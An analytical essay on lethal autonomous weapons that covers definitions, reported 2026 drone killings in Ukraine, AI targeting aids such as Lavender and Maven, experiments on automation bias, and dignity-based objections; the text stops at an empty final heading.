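# Should AI systems be allowed to decide whether to kill people, and does the public want them to?

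## Weapons that select their own targets, and how far their use has gone

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Some drones, missiles and fixed guns qualify, as do land mines under a broad definition. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether armies should be allowed to use such weapons against people. For most of that time, nobody could point to a clear case of one killing a person. Two reports from 2026, one about a Ukrainian weapon and one about a Russian weapon, come much closer to documenting such a case, though the evidence in both is weaker than the headlines suggest.

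### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on two functions, selecting a target and attacking it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls critical. Many other functions can be automatic without making a weapon autonomous in this sense. An autopilot that keeps a drone level, for example, doesn't select a target. A cruise missile that steers itself for hundreds of kilometres to a set of coordinates also falls outside the definition, because a person chose the target at those coordinates.

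A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to count as autonomous. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, interviewed by the news agency AFP for Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), counts an anti-personnel mine as autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". In this debate, "select" need only mean that a sensor, such as the mine's pressure plate, registers a condition someone fixed in advance and triggers the use of force. The definition does not depend on whether modern software does anything that deserves the word "decide".

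States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense uses a definition close to the one above, which includes weapons that a person supervises and could stop. France reserves the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation and engage targets beyond the framework their users set. A drone that hunts for tanks inside a box drawn on a map is autonomous under the American wording but probably not under the French one, since it never leaves the box. So a government can sincerely oppose "autonomous weapons" while building weapons that another government would call autonomous. France, for example, rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones.

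The closest thing to a shared definition comes from the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on the subject. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The draft covered such systems even if a person had set the parameters of the target. The group adopted revised wording on 4 September 2026, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition.

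The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the text a "working characterization", according to an automatic transcript of the session that the United Nations published. He explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He said a system counts if people give it a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack. He distinguished this from an attack on a specific group that the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The wording creates no treaty obligation, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

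### One attack, step by step

A small attack drone of the kind that both armies in Ukraine use in great numbers shows where the person drops out.

- **Launch.** Either kind of drone needs a person here. The pilot of an ordinary drone sends it up and keeps a video and control link to it. The crew of an autonomous drone does nearly all of its work at this point: it loads a route or pictures of the terrain, marks an area, and specifies what sorts of object to attack.
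- **Search.** The pilot watches the camera picture and steers. An autonomous drone can follow its programmed course by matching the ground below against the stored pictures, while its software scans the camera image for objects.
- **Recognition.** The pilot sees a shape, takes it for an enemy truck, and may ask a commander. In the autonomous drone, a program that engineers have trained on example images scores each shape by how closely it resembles the listed objects. A score above a preset threshold makes the shape a target. A low threshold produces more false targets and a high one more missed targets, and somebody has to choose between those errors before the flight, without having seen the truck in question.
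- **Attack.** The pilot dives the drone and can usually still pull away. Software steers the autonomous drone in, and if the drone has no radio link, nobody can call it off.

Many drones fall between these two, and they differ in how a person approves or can veto each attack. In one common design, the pilot chooses the target and software takes over for the last stretch. That drone is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person selected the target, but it shows why armies are moving toward autonomy. An enemy can jam the radio link of a piloted drone, most easily as the drone nears its target, while a drone that needs no link is immune to this kind of jamming. Militaries can therefore argue for removing the person because of jamming alone, without claiming that software judges better than a pilot.

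### An older example: the Harpy

Weapons that search for a target, recognise it and attack it with no person involved after launch have existed for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed one of them, the Harpy, which armies have fielded since the 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects something to hit. Its crew programs it on the ground before launch. When its receiver picks up a radar signal that matches a type stored in its memory, the Harpy dives on the source and explodes.

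A pilot typically fires an ordinary anti-radar missile at a radar that the aircraft's crew already has reason to believe is there. A Harpy crew may know only that the enemy probably has radars somewhere in the region, and the weapon itself finds specific radars and attacks them.

The Harpy is plainly an autonomous weapon by the definition above, yet it has provoked far less alarm than the newer drones, probably because it targets air-defence radars. These broadcast a distinctive signal, few civilian objects resemble them, and they are equipment, although their operators may die with them. Similar reasoning applies to guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Cheap cameras and image-recognition software have widened the range of things a machine can select. Trucks and people give off no identifying signal, but software can learn to pick them out from pictures.

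### The first reported killings

One of the first killings by an autonomous weapon may have happened in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces there had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters, and it classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel did not attribute any particular death to the drone, so the case remains doubtful.

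The account of the Ukrainian case comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. *New Scientist* published it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 with a "Terminator Mode" switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). In that mode, the drones searched an area and attacked what they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. He described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

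Nobody watched the attack as it happened. The drones sent back no video, and the count comes from piloted drones that flew over the area afterwards. Such a flight can show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not easily which drone hit what, or whether something else had struck the same spot in the meantime. The public account also lacks the names of the dead, footage from the attack and any Russian confirmation. The German broadcaster ntv presented the story as the manufacturer's claim in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). Later retellings have tended to present it as fact. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article that argues for a treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the drones killed "at least two combatants".

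Kokhanovskyy supplies drone technology, so he gains from a reputation for weapons that work. But admitting to the test was awkward, because Ukraine bans its drones from selecting human targets in the final stage of an attack without a person involved. It was perhaps less awkward at that event, where officials mentioned that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. On balance, it seems likely that the test took place, as a single trial, though the death toll is an inference from what was left on the ground.

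On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. A *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August, as summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. They found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module held unencrypted terrain images and code that listed the kinds of object to attack.

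The investigators reconstructed the attack from this. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was meant to find a propane tank on the approach and steer into it. Before it could do so, the drone failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel.

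Several established outlets carried the story, but all of them were repeating the *Times*, so their reports don't independently confirm it. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), on the news site Semafor, said experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop (a person approving the attack). The physical evidence is better than anything from Bakhmut, since reporters saw and photographed the computers in two recovered drones. But those were other drones from the same campaign, and the analysis of the code comes from one side in the war.

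Even if every detail is right, "killed by an autonomous weapon" could mislead, because no software selected those three people. A machine that was supposed to select a gas tank flew into a building near them. It is also debatable how much choice the operators left to the machine. They picked the station, which looks like a specific target, and let the software choose the tank, which looks like a category. The CCW chair's distinction does not clearly settle which description fits.

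These episodes are still exceptions. Meduza notes that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. AFP's November 2026 report for Gulf News likewise describes autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread use", though it mentions analysts who believe that Russia has used them in Ukraine and the United States in Iran. Both sides in Ukraine are working towards wider use. Ukrainian officials date the Russian trials over Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

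### What the law of war asks of an attack

Two rules, distinction and proportionality, come up in almost every argument about these weapons, and both apply to all weapons. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, not civilians or civilian objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.

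Distinction depends largely on recognition, and software can be good at recognising some targets, such as a radar or a tank. Recognising that a man with his hands half raised is surrendering is far harder. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit, and the answer changes with circumstances. Destroying the same truck may bring more advantage on the morning of an offensive than a week later. A Harpy cannot detect a bus parked beside the radar it is attacking, so the people who launch it have to judge beforehand that no bus is likely to be there, or that the radar is important enough to justify the harm.

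In Zaporizhzhia, people likewise decided before launch that the petrol station was a suitable target. It could be a lawful target only if it contributed effectively to Ukraine's military action. According to the Ukrainian account, the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. Nothing in that account suggests that it could detect bystanders or would have avoided them.

### Three separate questions

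Arguments about autonomous weapons often slide between three questions.

**Is such killing wrong in itself?** The Bakhmut test, as Kokhanovskyy describes it, separates this question from almost all others. The reported dead were enemy soldiers at the front, whom a Ukrainian pilot could lawfully have killed with an ordinary drone. Anyone who objects to their deaths in particular, and not to the war or to drones generally, must be objecting to the lack of a human decision, which better software would not change.

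**Is it dangerous?** That depends on whether machines hit the wrong people more often than soldiers do, and on what happens when many armies and other groups can buy the parts for a few hundred dollars. Better software might greatly reduce the danger, or it might increase it by making the weapons more attractive. Someone can see nothing wrong in the Bakhmut killings and still want a ban because of what happened in Zaporizhzhia.

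Surveys and experiments can measure whether people accept autonomous weapons, and governments may have reasons to heed the answer. A majority for or against these weapons would not by itself prove whether they are wrong or dangerous. People's answers may also depend on whether they picture a Harpy diving on a radar or a quadcopter searching a field for soldiers.

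## When the machine decides and when a person does

Anyone who objects to the Bakhmut killings because no person decided on them needs to explain what would have counted as a person deciding. A pilot watching a video link would presumably have counted. But somebody also chose the stretch of front and the moment of launch, and that person could reply that the soldiers died by a human decision, as other soldiers do.

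Making a lethal decision means, roughly, choosing whether to attack a particular person, or a group the decider has in view, while either answer is still open. A sentry who fires at a figure climbing the wire may decide in a second, but the answer has to depend on the facts about the target, as the decider sees them. One test is whether the person would have had a fair chance of noticing, and of answering differently, if the figure had been a medic or the name on the screen had belonged to a different man. An officer who would have said yes regardless has approved a procedure, and the target was chosen in the software or in the settings that somebody gave it.

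### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about military automation usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches the weapon attack by itself and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves the attacks or watches to stop them.

The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful, but they leave out what the person knows and how long they have to act. Jamming can instantly move a supervisor from on the loop to out of it, and a supervisor with three seconds to object can barely supervise even without jamming. Being in the loop guarantees less than it seems to, since an officer who presses "approve" every time meets the definition.

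Campaigners and many governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what the labels leave out. The British group Article 36 popularized it in 2013, but no treaty defines it, and the United States prefers a phrase about human judgment. Most versions require that a person understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to foresee what the attack will do. They also require that the person have time to think, be able to stop the attack, and be accountable for it afterwards.

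People disagree about how to apply this. Some would require it for every target, others only for an attack as a whole, which might include dozens of targets. Answerability also doesn't guarantee the other conditions. An army can punish an officer for a strike that the officer had no means of understanding, but this would make the officer a scapegoat, not someone in control. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, worry about the reverse problem, in which a machine creates a "moral buffer" between people and responsibility for what it does.

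### Five cases

A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine fully understands how it works and has plenty of time to think beforehand. But the soldier knows nothing about the person who will step on it, who may be a farmer fifteen years later, and cannot call off the attack. Somebody decided to lay the mine, but by the test above, nobody decides to kill the farmer.

Some anti-ship missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Suppose a crew fires one at an enemy frigate 100 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes about five and a half minutes to get there, and in that time a frigate doing 30 knots can move 5 kilometres. So the missile flies to the expected position, switches on its radar and searches. If the frigate is the only ship in the search area, the missile carries out the crew's decision, but if a ferry is there too, the missile's software determines which ship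 it hits. Whether the crew or the software chooses the target can therefore depend on what the crew knows about the traffic, even when the missile and its software are the same.

Missile defence is the standard example of a person on the loop. A missile that appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres out can arrive in a little over 80 seconds, and if ten arrive together, the crew has about eight seconds for each. Crews therefore switch the system to automatic and keep a veto. Few people object, because a correct interception usually kills nobody, but incorrect ones have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to three deaths. The Patriot units' established practice had been to favour the automatic settings. If a crew can see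 only the system's own label for an aircraft, it has little basis for deciding whether to use its veto.

A drone might have orders to attack any soldier in a marked field between two and four in the afternoon. The commander may have watched that field for days, and can answer for the order. But which people die depends on who walks into the field and how the program scores them. A soldier might come out at three o'clock to surrender, or a farmer might cross in a green jacket, and the commander cannot have considered either. Without a radio link, nobody can intervene. The drone is like the mine in this respect, although its trigger is far better and it has the advantage of stopping at four.

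In the last case, software produces a list of targets and an officer approves them one at a time. Such software is called a decision-support system because it only recommends, and a person formally decides. By the loop labels, this case has the most human control of the five, since nothing happens without the officer. But the officer may know less about a man on the list than the missile crew knew about the frigate.

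### Twenty seconds a target

The best-known example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Until then, according to Fortune (2024), the army had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Early in the war, it gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to check why the machine had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In the passage that made the investigation famous, excerpted in Longreads (2024), one source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he or she would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target, to make sure that it was male.

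An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target approves 180 an hour. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), so about 18 of those 180 would be the wrong people. Checking the target's sex would remove any women among the 18 but none of the men. If the officer spent ten minutes on each target instead, the 180 would take 30 hours.

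In 20 seconds, the officer can read a name and an age, glance at a location on a map, and compare the estimated number of bystanders with the permitted maximum. But at that level of detail, the errors that the column describes, such as listing a man who shares a militant's name or now has a militant's old phone number, look the same as correct entries. To catch them, the officer would have to open the messages and call records behind the score. The officer also has no time to find out who else is in the house that night, and nobody can judge whether the strike is proportionate without knowing that.

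The Israeli army replied that the computer's data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) supports part of this. It says that the early reports of officers having only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, it also says that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

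The 20-second figure comes from one source describing personal practice, so it isn't an average for the army. The two accounts can still both be true if commanders set the acceptable confidence level and officers then approved names with little scrutiny. In that case, the commanders made a human decision, but only about an error rate. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate accepts 1,000 mistaken names in every 10,000 without considering any of those people individually.

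### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff use it to identify targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the software helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. After a month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) in *Newsweek*.

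A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war. The more important measure is how much human attention each target received, which no published figure shows. An earlier comparison in Kahn and colleagues gives some idea of how much this could have changed. Using Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 2,000 people worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, each target would get 48 hours of work. With 20 people, it would get 29 minutes for every step from finding the target to writing the order.

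Defense One (2026) describes a specialist who matches targets to munitions, a lawyer who advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes, planners who turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff who write the orders. Defence Department policy still requires humans to select all targets. In a March video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

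All of that may be true of the strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. According to that account, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. Some analysts had noticed, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

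Accounts of the cause differ. An early *New York Times* report, repeated in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, blamed human error and coordinates that the Defense Intelligence Agency had failed to update. Bloomberg's later account adds compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, and EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as saying that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final call, though the inquiry's findings do not include this.

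Armies made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US blamed on faulty maps and databases. So the fair criticism is that the approval could not have caught the error in the record, not that Maven caused it. An officer who checks a proposed target against the database it came from will find that they match. Only a fresh look at the images would have revealed the playground, and that takes minutes that a faster process is designed to save.

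Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could well help, since a program can compare every entry with recent images without the lapses that boredom causes in people. But the officer who gives final approval may then be approving the combined output of two programs.

### Do people defer to machine advice?

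Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross team on the law of warfare, told Gault that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as most soldiers are (*AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, 2026). Experiments support the general concern, but their estimates of how strong the bias is vary widely.

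*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission run with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to impress on them what was at stake, and the robot advising them said that it could be wrong. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

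When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. When it agreed, they almost never changed it. After disagreement, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Decisions about firing followed much the same pattern. Somewhat reassuringly, people who had first seen civilians were less willing to switch than people who had first seen enemies.

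Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and with hindsight it was, but it is less clear that the participants were being foolish. A person who is right 72% of the time should defer to an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and participants did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. They also could not have told that its advice was random from how often it disagreed with them. It did so in six of the 12 rounds, and an independent adviser with 80% accuracy would have done so in four or five. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they have no way to check the advice, as when an officer sees only a name on a screen. None of the participants were soldiers, and the researchers stress that the task bore no resemblance to real targeting.

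Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to look. An adviser then suggested an answer, which the researchers had randomly made right or wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an algorithm, and as either well tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

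With AI advice, the switching rate depended on how much people knew about AI. It was 20% among those with the least background, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is the riskiest amount. The pattern fits that conclusion, but switching wasn't always a mistake, because half the advice was correct. People who had scored perfectly in practice switched less often, so self-confidence also plays a part.

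Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the picture against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, including rounds where the advice was right in the total. In a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, before chatbots were common, so training may not explain the whole gap.

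The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably much too high, because the study seems to have included rounds where the machine agreed with a correct first answer. Anyone who sensibly kept their answer in those rounds would be counted as rejecting good advice. With five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 702 people would produce about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 counted in the study.

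Ignoring a machine can kill people, though. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

People also seem warier of machines on openly moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But participants were describing their own behavior, and people who defer without noticing won't report it. This wariness also may not extend to a target list, which looks like a matter of fact the computer has already looked up rather than a moral dilemma.

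Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has less reason to open the file on the next one.

### Deciding in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that in most of these cases commanders make the decision when they set the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon carries it out. War has long worked this way. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and the law puts its duties on the people who plan and order an attack without requiring them to consider each victim separately. A drone that attacks only soldiers might even spare a farmer whom shells on the same field would have killed. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that what critics of target lists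 blame on the software is mostly human error, unless an army's procedures require operators to follow the software uncritically.

The comparison with artillery is limited because a commander who shells the field must first judge whether the attack is acceptable given everyone who may be there, including the farmer. The drone's commander leaves it to the software to tell the farmer from the soldiers, and may never have considered the farmer. Defenders can answer that commanders also rely on the judgment of patrols they send out, but in a patrol, people make the lethal decisions that the commander has left open.

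How much this matters depends on how much the commander has left open. A commander who sends a Harpy after radars has settled nearly everything in advance, while an order to attack "any soldier who isn't surrendering" leaves a lot to the machine. The size of the area and the length of time matter just as much. A commander who has been watching one square kilometre can probably say who will be in it for the next ten minutes. An order that covers 100 square kilometres for a full day is 14,400 times as broad (area multiplied by time), and hardly anyone attacked under it will be someone the commander could have had in mind.

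## Dignity and whether a killing needs a human mind behind it

Suppose a drone spends a full day over those 100 square kilometres and kills only lawful targets. Many people would still object, because nobody considered any of the dead before they died. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone weighs that person's life and acts for the right reasons.
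2. A machine can neither weigh a life nor act for reasons.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person does the weighing in its place.
4. So a machine may not make the decision to kill, however accurate it is.

People who make the argument often leave out the third line, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If the officer who launched the drone has already weighed the lives it will take, it may not matter that the drone can't weigh them.

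The dignity objection would remain even if the technology improved, unlike the objection that drones mistake farmers for soldiers, which lapses once engineers fix the fault. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the two by asking whether machines can target properly and then whether they should, even if they can. Koch notes in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that a prohibition based on dignity stays the same when the technology changes, which gives campaigners a practical reason to favor the second question. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want a ban and advise putting dignity first, partly because a campaign built on harm to civilians could collapse if the software improved.

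### Dignity, respect and reasons

Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, starts from the legal right not to be killed arbitrarily. In his view, killing even a lawful target is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether force is necessary in that case. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights lawyers widely reject such laws because the judge cannot consider the individual prisoner. An engineer who writes targeting criteria into a drone likewise decides the deaths of people nobody has seen yet. Heyns also takes up the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that people have no authority to kill without thinking, so they cannot give that authority to a machine. Some governments have since used the dignity argument in the CCW talks, according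 to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

The death penalty comparison is weaker than it looks. A prisoner threatens nobody, and the judge could choose another sentence, but the law of war lets soldiers shoot an enemy because of his uniform, whatever he deserves as an individual. Rosert and Sauer argue that soldiers have dignity too, and that a machine reduces its victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery". But a sniper who fires at a uniform doesn't know much about his victim either.

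Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* offers a version of the dignity argument that fits war better. It builds on Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A sniper can meet this standard without knowing his target's name. He has to see the target as a human being who might have a right to be left alone, and judge that the man has no such right because he is a combatant. When a drone selects the target, nobody seems to make that judgment about him.

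A third version concerns the killer's motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, ask readers to imagine a soldier who goes to war out of racial hatred but obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still think something was wrong with his killings. A sociopath who follows the rules but cannot see the moral reasons behind them is a closer match to a machine. If an army should avoid sending him, it should avoid sending a machine for the same reason, since a machine acts for no reasons at all.

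This example might mislead. People may dislike a sociopath with a rifle because they expect him to break the rules sooner or later, and although the example stipulates that he won't, that is hard to believe of a real person. In the third version, Purves and colleagues argue that the lack of right reasons always counts against using the machine, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machine makes far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. The dignity version defended by Heyns, and by Rosert and Sauer, allows no such trade-off.

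### Artillery, mines and thoughtless soldiers

If someone must weigh each life separately, most of modern war is impermissible, including artillery fire. Objectors could say that weighing the lives as a group is enough, but then a drone's commander can do that too.

A more promising reply is that whoever orders an artillery barrage accepts the death of everyone under it, while the commander of an autonomous drone leaves software to choose which of the people it finds to kill.

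This reply has the odd consequence that a mine able to recognise soldiers and spare farmers would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the first selects its victims. Purves and colleagues accept this, but add that the selective mine would still be better at sparing civilians. They can say so because they allow other reasons to outweigh their objection. Someone who treats dignity as absolute has to either condemn both mines or prefer the ordinary one, even though it also kills farmers.

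Sparrow points out that many people already feel uneasy about mines, so comparing drones to mines may be a reason to condemn both rather than to accept drones. But the campaign that won a treaty against anti-personnel mines argued that they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, as Rosert and Sauer themselves describe. The treaty is therefore poor evidence that governments think mines violate the dignity of the soldiers they kill.

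Like a machine, a frightened conscript who fires at a moving shape hasn't weighed the decision to kill, and neither has an officer who approves a named target in 20 seconds. People who object to machines making these decisions can consistently condemn the officer too, and many do. The conscript is a harder case for them, because few people would call the shot wrong if the shape was an attacking enemy. Heyns replies that some people lack any sense of the importance of life, but machines "by their very nature can never have it". Purves and colleagues similarly contrast an army that fails to screen out every sociopath with one that recruits them as a matter of policy.

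These replies make the demand for a human mind easier to defend by weakening it. They support a rule that armies should entrust killing only to beings able to weigh the value of a life, whether or not they do so in a given case. That is a sensible rule for choosing soldiers, but much of its appeal comes from the expectation that people who can reflect will behave better, which is an empirical question.

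### What the victim loses

Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, identifies the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher as the main critic of the dignity argument. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), Birnbacher calls dignity an open concept that lets fierce opponents "speak with one voice". By Sharkey's account, Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of individual rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being used merely as a means. He doesn't think an attack by a machine is in itself humiliating, and he notes that soldiers know what war involves.

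Birnbacher thinks civilians have a stronger complaint, because living under unpredictable weapons that only one side has could cause dread severe enough to violate their dignity, much as torture does. But piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread. Koch, writing in Ethik und Militär, suggests that precise weapons that kill at once might even be better for dignity than crude ones that leave people to die slowly.

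The usual reply is that people can be wronged without feeling it. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) gives the example of a peeping Tom who never gets caught, and Sparrow that of soldiers who mutilate a corpse. Both examples support the reply, but in both the wrongdoer does something extra to the victim, as when the peeping Tom takes away someone's privacy. A machine that kills a lawful target does nothing to him that a pilot wouldn't have done. He does lack another person's consideration, but whether anyone owed him that is the point in dispute. Lim (2019) similarly argues in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

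The Strategy Bridge also describes a drone that its operator can switch between remote control and autonomous mode. If only autonomous killing violates dignity, then after a strike only the operator knows whether the dead man's dignity was violated. This is awkward, as the article says, but not contradictory. It suggests that any wrong lies mainly in how the killers behaved.

Objectors can accept this and base their objection on the duties of those who kill. Rosert and Sauer partly do so when they argue that the manner of killing matters even more to the society that does it than to the person who dies. They say a society risks losing touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier's conscience bears the burden of killing. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, likewise argues that these weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the targets. This approach avoids Birnbacher's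 criticism, but evidence could refute the claim that automation makes societies callous, so the objection becomes contingent on the facts. It also implies that some soldiers should carry guilt so that everyone else stays humane.

Critics often add that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. Rosert and Sauer answer that proportionality is vague too, and lawyers use it every day. That seems right, but the larger difficulty is that the clearest violations of dignity in war, such as torture and the mutilation of the dead, involve more than killing.

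### The possibility of mercy

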